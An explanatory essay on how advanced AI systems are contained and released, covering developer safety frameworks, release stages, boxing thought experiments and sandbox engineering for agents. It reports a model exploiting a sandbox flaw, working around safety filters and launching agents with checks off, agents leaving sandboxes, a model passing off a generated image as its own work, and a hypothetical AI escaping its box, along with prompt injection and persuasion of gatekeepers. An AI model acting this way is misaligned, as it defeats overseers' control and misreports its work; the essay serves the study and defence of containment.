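# Would a new AI be let loose, and who decides? Containment, restraints and release of advanced AI systems

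## What it means to let an AI loose

An AI model such as Claude, Gemini or one of the GPT models behind ChatGPT is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. During training, a company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the program and adjusts billions of numbers until the program answers well. These numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

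For some years, most people used AI models by typing a question and reading the reply. An agent is a model that works towards a goal in steps. It uses a tool such as a browser or a command line, looks at the result and picks its next action. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, can be used to fill out online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and install and test software. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model released in November 2026, describes engineering jobs that run for days, with one agent directing more than a thousand others. For each of these actions, somebody has to give the agent access to an account, a network or a machine.

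### Two kinds of limit

"Letting an AI loose" can mean lifting its containment or removing its trained-in restraints. Containment is the set of outside limits that people place on where an AI runs and which networks, tools, accounts and machines it can reach. Trained-in restraints are limits that training puts into the model's own behaviour, such as refusing a request or respecting a stated boundary.

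A hypothetical case shows the difference between the two. A pharmacy chain uses a model to manage its stock. The model runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which an agent can run code without reaching other systems. Its allowlist (a list of the only destinations or actions permitted, with everything else blocked) contains only the chain's stock database, so the model can only read stock levels and write draft orders. It has also been trained to refuse some requests, including any to disguise one large order of opioids as many small ones.

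After a few months the chain decides that checking drafts by hand takes too long. It gives the model access to the suppliers' websites, a payment account and an email address, and control of the warehouse robot that fetches boxes. This removes almost all the containment. But nobody has retrained the model, and when a dishonest manager asks it to split up the opioid order, it still refuses.

Meanwhile, a safety researcher takes a copy of the same model and trains it to stop refusing requests, to learn the worst it could do. This copy will plan the disguised order in detail, but it runs on a computer with no network connection, so it can't send the plan to anyone.

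Developers routinely do what the researcher did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes testing a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Biologists and chemists used it to judge how much the model could help someone build a weapon, because refusals would have hidden part of what it could do.

The two kinds of limit also fail in different ways. Containment works whatever the model is inclined to do, as long as it has no gaps, but an owner who wants a useful agent has to keep opening them. A trained-in restraint goes wherever the weights go, but it is only a tendency, which clever wording can get around and further training can remove. Ideally each backs up the other, so that a model would not exploit a gap in its sandbox. However, an outside partner of Anthropic that tested Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files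 outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

Companies add protections around the models their customers use, including filters that check requests and answers, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. These protections and the restraints trained into the model are together called "safeguards". A company can loosen some safeguards without changing the model. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with some of those blocks relaxed, to people and organisations it has vetted.

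### The rules developers write for themselves

The developer usually decides how much freedom its model gets, and most large developers decide under rules they wrote themselves. They publish these rules as safety frameworks, which state which test results require which protections before work or release continues. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such frameworks. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. Eight set out conditions under which the company would halt development.

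OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering without a human when connected to laboratory equipment. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and the company committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards.

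OpenAI's procedure is internal. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This power provides a check on the evidence but falls well short of a veto over a release.

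Such a framework may not bind the company that wrote it very firmly, because the company can rewrite it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development if protections fell behind. In the version that took effect in July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the framework voluntary and declines to commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. Laws have begun to make such frameworks slightly more binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, although the developer still defines the thresholds.

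Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model from its system card, the report a developer publishes on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic publishes a card alongside each release, so a good deal has already happened to the model by the time the public can read about it.

### The steps from training to release

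A model gains freedom by stages. The order below is typical, though developers skip steps and sometimes go back.

Training and testing come first, and a model can be a hazard even at this stage, before anyone has decided to release it. The unfinished model should run code only in a sandbox, and the developer's own research staff decide what the sandbox lets through. They can reverse almost everything at this stage by stopping the run or deleting the copy, but not a theft of the weights or anything an agent does outside a sandbox that leaks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes growing risks from developing and testing models internally, and discusses strengthening containment "across all stages of the training process".

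Next the developer puts the model to work on its own coding and research. It usually needs no outside permission for this, and it can continue for as long as management likes, even if it never releases the model. Under OpenAI's framework, though, if a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the company should have protections against its misbehavior in place before large-scale internal use. A developer can withdraw a model at any time, but the code the model has written remains, and some of it may be used to build its successor. Anthropic gives this as a reason to expect the danger of AI sabotage to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how the next one is trained and the evidence people use to judge its safety. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting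 additional agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task in all of them.

Vetted access means release only to organisations or people that the developer or a government has approved. The developer normally draws up the list and can remove names from it. This stage may be short. One class of Anthropic models went from being available to a handful of organisations to having a public version in under three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

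The next stage is public access with safeguards. The company's leadership decides whether to grant it, and the weights stay on computers that the company controls, so customers send requests and get answers without holding the model. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic passes many requests about biology or cybersecurity to a less capable model, and by default it keeps customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A company can also withdraw the whole service. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 and later restored it.

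*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 rules, argues that misuse of such models is a relatively low-stakes problem because small misuse will probably come first, people will notice it, and the company can then withdraw the model. It applies this argument to biological and chemical misuse as well as to hacking. The argument holds only if the first serious misuse is small, because withdrawing a model cannot undo a break-in or erase instructions that someone has already saved.

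Open-weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. The developer decides whether to do this and cannot reverse the decision, because it cannot recall the copies. It also loses control of both kinds of limit, since whoever downloads the weights chooses what the model may reach and can train the restraints out of it, as the researcher did in the pharmacy example.

An AI can be given control of physical machines at any point after testing. A different party often makes this decision, namely the firm that builds or operates the car, robot or weapon, overseen by a regulator or military command. An operator can disconnect the model from the machine in a moment, but that can't undo an injury the machine has already caused.

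### How far AI competes with people

These decisions would matter less if the models could do little. "Competing with humans" is a vague phrase, but for one kind of work it means fairly precisely that a client who paid a professional for a job would have accepted the AI's version instead.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built a test on that idea in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They collected 240 projects, nearly all of which freelancers had already been paid to do, in fields such as product design, architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken the professional about 29 hours and cost $633, and the median cost was $200. An AI agent gets the same written brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects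 that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. By summer 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of the early rise came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) noted in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. By the time of the Fable 5 result, the evaluators allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Better conditions are less likely to explain the latest jump. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.1, from September, scored 17.9%, and its successor scored more than double that about ten weeks later.

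The work was uneven, at least in the summer. One brief asked for a new version of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs still looked amateurish. When GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom, it submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. Evaluators have to open the files to catch such problems. The Center for AI Safety found that an automated judge overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, so the published scores rest on human judgement.

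Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people, so the 41.3% rate does not mean that AI can do two-fifths of all jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that each task also comes with everything the worker needs, and no client changes their mind halfway. They expect AI that scores highly to change jobs more than abolish them, with people spending more of the day delegating and checking. That seems right for an architect or a video producer on a company's staff, but it is less reassuring for freelancers, who make their living from self-contained projects. In November 2026, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork reported in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew.

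Developers and governments are setting limits on systems that already compete for paid work, and they revise those limits every few months as new models arrive. Four questions apply to each case: what the limit was, who set it, how long it lasted, and what ended it. A limit can end because the people who set it decide to lift it, a rival puts pressure on them, a government orders it, or an AI gets past it.

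## The sealed AI in thought experiments and proofs

People were arguing about how to seal off a powerful AI decades before anyone could build one. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker and colleague of Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Humans would then never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

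Under that proviso, the owners learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. Until they have its answer and some reason to believe it, they need another way to restrain it. The obvious candidate is containment, which means running the machine on a computer with no outside connections and talking to it through one narrow link. Later writers called this "boxing".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought boxing was hopeless in the long run. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with a limited data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly. While a master spent one minute reading a message, the prisoner would have the equivalent of almost two years to compose the next. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them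 free. The argument holds only if the prisoner thinks very fast and the masters act on what they read.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed growing an AI inside a simulated world, with no information passing in or out. The AI could learn about human psychology from any information that got in, and could influence people through any that got out. But a perfect seal would also stop the makers from observing the AI, which would leave them no reason to build it.

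### An AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", a boxed AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Part of the appeal of an oracle is that people could agree on what a safe one is, as Stuart Armstrong argued in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each want different values in an AI that acted freely, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

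The box's physical barriers are fairly easy to specify. Armstrong suggests a metal cage that blocks radio signals, no moving parts under the machine's control, explosives with a person willing to detonate them, and a concrete bunker around all of it. He prefers simple barriers to sophisticated ones because a machine without limbs might hack an electronic lock but couldn't break through a wall.

None of this makes the oracle's answers safe, which is the proposal's central difficulty. A system sealed well enough to be harmless is of little use, because every useful answer lets it affect the outside world. If the oracle designs a drug and doctors prescribe it to thousands of patients, the oracle has affected their bodies without leaving its bunker. Armstrong worries about "poison pills" hidden in technology that its users can't fully inspect, and that an economy could come to depend on the oracle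 so heavily that nobody would dare to turn it off.

How bad this is depends on the question. If someone asks for the prime factors of a large number, only one set of factors is correct and anyone can check it by multiplying, so the oracle has almost no room to slip in anything of its own. If someone asks for a drug, thousands of different molecules might pass the early tests, and the oracle picks which one people get.

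The owners can also restrict the answers the oracle is able to give. Armstrong considers allowing only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each such answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, so a thousand of them could hide a message of roughly 200 characters. If the oracle may state a probability to three significant figures, each answer carries about ten bits, and the same message needs only about 160 answers. Restricting the answers slows manipulation considerably, but it doesn't help much when the owners are asking whether to do something irreversible, because one false "yes" is enough to cause the harm.

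Armstrong also suggests an audit. The owners ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. After the oracle has answered, they pick a thousand answers at random and check each one exhaustively. The oracle can't know in advance which answers they will pick, so the audit gives a good estimate of how often it is wrong. However, an oracle that told one lie in a million answers would escape such an audit 999 times out of 1,000. The method also excludes questions that people could never answer, which are the main reason to want a superintelligent oracle.

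Armstrong expected the larger gains to come from work on the oracle's motivation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has argued against boxing for more than twenty years, wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that an oracle needs at least the goal of answering, since something has to steer how it gathers information and picks one answer out of all the possible ones. He was replying to some people who propose an oracle and assume that it has no motivation because it merely answers. He added that "answer the way the programmers meant, and do nothing else" is very hard to specify. Even a spinning hard drive has tiny physical effects outside the box, so a rule against all outside effects would forbid the oracle from running.

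If an oracle's reward depends on how people react to its answers, it has a reason to influence them. A later design, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to remove that reason. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the answer, and a computer stores it and later scores it against what happened. The oracle earns reward only on those occasions, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. I think this is the neatest idea in the oracle literature, but it works only for questions whose answers later become known, such as next month's share prices. It also assumes that the builders can make a system that cares only about that reward.

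### Talking a way out of the box

Somebody has the power to open the seal, whatever it is made of. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing whether that person could be persuaded to let the AI out, using a role-play over text chat. One player acts as an AI in a box and the other as its gatekeeper. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to release the AI.

Yudkowsky suggested rules in *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002), after the second game. The gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours but may resist in any way, including flatly refusing or dropping out of character. The AI player may lie and promise anything inside the story, but may not use real bribes or threats, or trick the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase by accident. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

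Nathan Russell played the first gatekeeper in March 2002 and stood to receive $10 for keeping the AI in. David McFadzean played the second in July, for $20. Both had said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, after people began offering thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. In total he won three of the five games, the figure Armstrong also gives.

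Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 further games. According to Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Corwin set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. They don't say how many games Corwin won, only that both men won on "many - but not all" occasions. Other people have played since, including a gatekeeper who described losing a two-hour game in the post *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

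These games counter the claim that a person who has resolved to say no can always keep saying it, because some people who had firmly resolved to do so gave in to a human within an evening. The games can't show how often this would happen. Three wins among Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. They were nothing like one, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

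Yudkowsky wanted the transcripts kept secret so that nobody could read one and decide that they would have held out. The secrecy makes the results harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper yielded to something a real AI could use. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have let the AI win so that other people would take the danger seriously, a reason that wouldn't apply if the AI were real. The stakes are also a little unclear. Under the 2002 rules, the AI player pays if he fails, but in a much later retelling by Yudkowsky, the gatekeeper put up the $20 and lost it.

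It is also unclear whether the game is easier or harder for the AI than real confinement would be. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose, and could consult colleagues or walk away from the keyboard. But a real AI might have months instead of two hours, could win by trickery, and might be much more persuasive than any human player.

There is now much better evidence on whether AI systems can out-persuade humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, with the analysis plans fixed in advance. The AI systems were more persuasive than human persuaders ranging from laypeople to experts with strong incentives to win. Shifting people's views in an experiment is still some way from getting a trained guard to break the one rule of the job, but Yudkowsky's critics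 can no longer dismiss superhuman persuasion as pure speculation.

An owner could respond by putting several people in charge of the AI's release, or by not letting it hold conversations. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, worked on the second option in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), which ranks levels of communication by how much information they let through. At the strict end, the AI may only choose among a few fixed answers, which again limits its usefulness.

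### What the impossibility proof rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues argued that total containment is impossible in principle, however careful the guards are, because of a limit on what any computer can calculate.

The limit comes from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. It would stop if the prediction was "runs for ever" and run for ever if the prediction was "stops", so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

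Alfonseca and colleagues picture containment as a checker that works out what an AI would do and halts it if the result would be harmful. Their argument against such a checker goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. Give it any program and any input, and it always finishes and correctly reports whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody knows whether T stops when it runs on I.
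3. Write a new program, W, which first runs T on I. If T ever stops, W goes on to do something harmful.
4. Provided that T does no harm while it runs, W causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs for ever.
5. So Harm's verdict on W also reveals whether T stops. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem.
6. No program can solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

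The proof is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that no single checker can give the right verdict on all possible programs. It may still be possible to establish that a particular program is safe, just as anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will halt.

A checker is also possible if it can return "don't know". An owner could then refuse to run any program the checker hasn't cleared. But a cautious checker will fail to clear many harmless programs, and perhaps nearly all the interesting ones.

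More importantly, neither physical confinement nor an allowlist depends on prediction. If someone runs an unknown program on a computer with no network connection and cuts the power after an hour, the program will certainly halt, whatever it would otherwise have done. The proof even relies on something like confinement, because step 4 needs T to run without hurting anyone. That is easy to grant if T is a pure calculation whose output is connected to nothing.

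The argument does affect the oracle's answers. Before people act on an answer, somebody has to judge what will follow, and no procedure can do that correctly for every conceivable answer. But the same is true of advice from an engineer or a doctor, and people manage by checking what they can and limiting how much they risk on the rest. The serious difficulty with a superintelligent adviser is that human checking may fall far short, which would be a problem regardless of Turing's proof.

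In practice, boxes fail for more ordinary reasons, such as software bugs. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a hypothetical, very capable AI whose only goal is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number the game can store for it, 2³¹ − 1. The AI finds the same bugs, then notices that the software around the game can record even larger numbers. It looks for flaws there too and ends up running on an ordinary server. It broke out both times to raise its score, without speaking to a gatekeeper or having freedom as a goal.

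*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by the same three researchers, reported on their search of a public database of security flaws. Every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. This is already a practical concern, since OpenAI agents left their sandboxes in 2026.

Disconnecting the computer from all networks, known as air-gapping, offers limited protection. Developers may add a connection to get round a technical problem. Even a perfect air gap does not stop the AI from tampering with the tests and logs inside it, which researchers need to decide whether the AI is safe. Babcock and colleagues also point out that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

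### Whether anyone would keep it sealed

Babcock and colleagues sort containment by how much it hinders the work. Light containment is about as much trouble as adding a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely limits the AI's usefulness. Most earlier proposals were heavy, including the one that limits an AI to multiple-choice answers, and the three researchers doubted that competitive projects would accept them. They thought nothing beyond light containment was necessary or likely to be adopted for the AI research of 2016.

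They also had a more modest aim for the box than its critics assumed. They saw containment as a temporary way to test an AI while researchers worked on making it safe to release, because developers are unlikely to get that right at the first attempt.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think events have made the debate obsolete. On the book's website, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* opens with "They won't." Fifteen years earlier, they recall, sceptics insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. They replied that an AI with no effect on the world would be "safe, but useless". Developers have since connected their systems to the internet without any AI having to persuade them. They let models run code and gave them access to email and calendars, because a model with access makes more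 money.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people often misread their older argument as a claim about persuasion. Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, who is to build some miraculous technology from its instructions. She will have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act in the physical world through her without persuading her to let it out.

Yudkowsky and Soares are clearly right about products, since companies sell agents by advertising what they can reach. But "They won't" goes too far for testing, because developers do run unfinished models in sandboxes, which is roughly the temporary use that Babcock and colleagues had in mind. The remaining disagreement is about how much a temporary seal would help. Babcock and colleagues hoped it would give people time to find and fix faults. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could verify a superintelligence's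 work however long they had it in the box.

Competition makes it even harder to keep an AI sealed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, the future would belong to an AI from somebody more reckless. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* had argued similarly that an AI that only gives advice has to wait for slow humans, so a rival's army of robots would overrun its owners. Another commenter replied that if researchers can cooperate on safe AI at all, they can also agree to build only oracles. Such an agreement would now have to cover companies whose main products are agents and require them to remove the access their customers pay for.

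## How a sandbox for an AI agent is built

Engineers who build a sandbox for an agent decide what it may reach for a particular job and put barriers around the rest.

The barriers usually surround the agent's tools, not the model. When a programmer uses Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, the model runs in a data centre. It sends commands to open a file or run a test, for example, and software on another machine carries them out. The sandbox surrounds that software and needs at least one opening, for the connection to the model.

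Security engineers generally plan for the worst case. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) assumes from the start that an attacker already controls everything the agent does. The most likely cause is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, bug report or other text that the agent will read. Restraints learned in training may not stop the model from obeying those instructions, so the sandbox's limits have to work even when it does.

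### From process limits to virtual machines

Every operating system has a core program, the kernel, that controls the computer's memory, disks and network. To use these, other programs must send the kernel requests known as system calls, for example to open a file. Methods of isolating an agent differ mainly in how much of the real machine's kernel its commands can reach.

Process limits are the lightest method. The agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the user's machine, and the kernel refuses some of their requests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines two Linux features of this kind. One restricts which folders and network ports a program can use, and the other blocks whole types of system call. Starting a command this way took about 6 milliseconds, which matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. A database ran as fast as it did without a sandbox.

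The machine's owner has to trust the whole kernel, because one serious flaw in it could let a program get past the rules. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws. They recommend a small virtual machine instead for running hostile code on a machine that many customers share.

A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with separate files, network connections and list of running programs. It also packages the program with the software it needs. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) reviews earlier measurements in which containers ran at almost full speed and lost time mainly on heavy reading and writing of data. Containers take longer to start than a process sandbox, at around 300 milliseconds in Wang and Zheng's comparison, and somebody has to prepare and update the package. The owner still has to trust the kernel, because all the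 containers on a machine share it. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects them all.

gVisor, a Google project, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. The substitute runs as an ordinary program, without the real kernel's powers, and handles the container's system calls. The owner has to trust gVisor's code and the smaller part of the real kernel that gVisor itself uses.

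This detour takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and that reading files in sequence took 20 to 40% longer. The delay hardly affected those agents, because they waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each reply from the model. The detour can matter more to a programmer, because some tools for building software rely on fine details of the real kernel and may run slowly or fail under gVisor.

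A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes control of that kernel controls only the simulated computer. To reach the real one, it would also have to get through the program that runs the simulation. The owner has to trust that program, the host software that supports it and the processor.

Full virtual machines are slow to start and use a lot of memory, so engineers often strip them down into "microVMs". Amazon built one such system, Firecracker, for its cloud service Lambda. According to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026), Firecracker keeps network and disk access but drops support for USB devices and graphics processors. Without a graphics processor, an agent can't do much machine-learning research. Firecracker starts in roughly 100 milliseconds or a little more, fast enough to give every job its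 own machine.

The bigger drawback of a separate machine is often inconvenience. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed users of coding agents, including 33 who had used some kind of sandbox. Eight complained about getting network connections to work, eight about having to set everything up from scratch, and seven about moving files in and out.

These methods don't form a strict ranking. A container is weaker than a microVM, but Prasakis declines to say whether macOS's built-in process limits are also weaker than a microVM, because the answer depends on the attack and on how well each product is written.

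### Airlock and hardware protection

With all of these methods, the real machine's software enforces the barrier, so an agent that takes over that machine can also change the rules and the logs. After OpenAI agents left their sandboxes in 2026, researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft responded in November with *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design that moves the rules out of the agent's reach. It uses two "confidential" virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects so that even the real machine's operating system can't read or change it.

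One machine holds the agent and its tools. The other, the Airlock machine, holds the rules, the credentials and the log. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own, only one connection for network traffic and one for files, both leading to the Airlock machine. When the agent tries to open a secure website, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The request passes to the Airlock machine through an area of memory that only the two machines can use.
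2. The Airlock machine checks the destination and the type of request against the user's rules.
3. If the rules allow it, the Airlock machine sends a record to an outside log that accepts new entries but never alters old ones.
4. Once the log confirms the record, the Airlock machine opens the connection itself. If the site needs a password or key, it adds the real one. The agent has only a fake.

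An agent that takes over its own machine's kernel still faces the same checks. If it also took over the Airlock machine, the rules would no longer hold, but it couldn't erase earlier entries in the outside log. It could at most hide some file accesses and less sensitive network records from the last few seconds.

The owner has to trust the processor, its built-in software and everything on the Airlock machine. The user also has to choose sensible rules, because Airlock can't detect whether a permitted action is harmful. Airlock also doesn't close every covert channel. An agent that colluded with the host could still signal to it, for example through the timing of its operations.

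Abdollahi and colleagues measured the slowdown on 12 agent tasks, running each six times with and without the second machine. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. The data rate between the agent and the software that supervises it fell by 51 to 70% in a separate test, and the agent's local work took a third longer. But the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, so the user would notice little of this. Turning on the outside log added another 4%.

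These figures are provisional. No commercial chip yet had the Arm security features the design needs, so the researchers imitated them in software on a development board, and they expect real chips to be faster. Their experiments tested only whether Airlock works and how fast it runs. The case for its security rests on an analysis of the design, and would be more convincing if capable agents had tried and failed to get out.

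### Limits on what passes through

Isolation controls where an agent's commands run, but even an agent in the strongest virtual machine can email out a company's secrets if it has access to them and to an email account. So engineers also limit what the agent can access, following two old principles of computer security.

The principle of least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Podala Narasimha applies it to each task separately, so an agent that reads error logs and later repairs a server should have different permissions for each job.

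The second principle, complete mediation, requires every effect the agent has on the outside world to pass through a checkpoint. One unchecked route can make all the other checks useless. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives this as the reason for restricting both files and the network. A hijacked agent could send out private keys over an open network, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

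The checks also have to run somewhere the agent can't alter them. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four popular personal-assistant agents, including OpenClaw, which can use its owner's files, email and calendar. In all four, the code that checked access to files had the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-handling code could probably get past the file checks.

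All the agent's network traffic usually goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each request against an allowlist of sites. A simple allowlist doesn't restrict what the agent does on an allowed site, and many useful sites accept uploads. Sandlock can therefore also check the type of request, for example to let an agent read a page but not post to it. To do this with encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it, so the user has to set up the software in the sandbox to trust the proxy.

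A credential is safest outside the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the password to the company's code store. When the agent submits a change, a proxy checks that it is going to the one branch, or separate line of work, that the task allows, and only then adds the real credential. When an agent acts for a person, Podala Narasimha recommends permitting only actions that both are entitled to take. Otherwise a junior employee could use an agent with broader permissions to do things the employee isn't allowed to do.

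Read-only files and quotas limit the damage from mistakes as well as attacks. In Podala Narasimha's sample configuration, the agent can't change system files and gets one processor, one gigabyte of memory and half a gigabyte of temporary storage. The paper also recommends caps on spending and on how fast the agent can act, for example to stop an agent that keeps restarting the same server because earlier restarts haven't helped.

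People can require an agent to get their approval before it takes some actions, ideally those that are hard to undo. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex by default must get approval before it edits files outside its working folder or runs a command that needs the network.

Podala Narasimha also suggests a rule of thumb for combining these limits. A person should approve any task that needs an agent to read untrusted text, have access to private data or powerful actions, and be able to communicate with the outside, because serious harm usually requires all three.

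### Fixing a bug inside a sandbox

Suppose an online shop finds that some of its invoices are wrong by a penny, and an engineer asks an agent to fix the fault. The agent needs the invoice code, the libraries that code uses, some orders that produce the error, a connection to the model and a way to submit its work. It doesn't need the customer database, the payment system, the live website or the company's email, although the engineer may have access to all of them.

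The engineer could set these limits:

| What the agent needs | Limit | Useful action lost |
|---|---|---|
| The code | A fresh copy of the invoice program, in a microVM that the shop deletes afterwards | Checking whether the fix would break the shop's other programs |
| Permission to edit | Can change the program and add tests; deployment settings are read-only | Fixing the fault if a wrong setting causes it |
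| Libraries | A script installs them before the agent starts | Switching to a newer version that already has a fix |
| The network | Allowlist contains only the model | Looking up documentation or similar bugs |
| Orders that show the error | Invented orders only | Reproducing an error that only real records trigger |
| A way to hand in the fix | A credential, held by a proxy, that works for one branch and expires after two hours | Putting the fix on the live website |
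| Computing power | Two processors, four gigabytes of memory, two hours | Running the full set of tests, which takes six hours |

The engineer starts the microVM, and the script downloads the libraries. The network then closes, except for the connection to the model. The cloud version of Codex works much the same way by default, and it also removes passwords and other secrets before the agent begins.

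The agent runs the invented orders and gets the same error. It finds that the program rounds the tax on each item when it should round the total, so it corrects the calculation and adds a test. It then tries to look up the official rounding rule on the tax authority's website, but the proxy blocks the request. The agent asks for access, and the engineer grants read-only access to that one site until the task ends. Twenty minutes later the agent submits its branch. The engineer reads the change, starts the six-hour tests on another machine, and puts the fix on the live website the next morning.

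Now suppose that the original bug report came from a customer, who had hidden an instruction in it to send the shop's code to an outside address. The agent might obey, but the proxy would block the connection. Because the agent has read untrusted text and has access to private code, the allowlist is the main protection against a leak, and each site the engineer adds to it makes that protection a little weaker.

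The limits also have a drawback for the shop. If only real orders had triggered the error, the agent might have spent its two hours finding nothing, and the engineer would have been tempted to give it the customer database. It would be better to copy the few faulty orders and remove the names and addresses, but that takes a person's time, which the agent was supposed to save.

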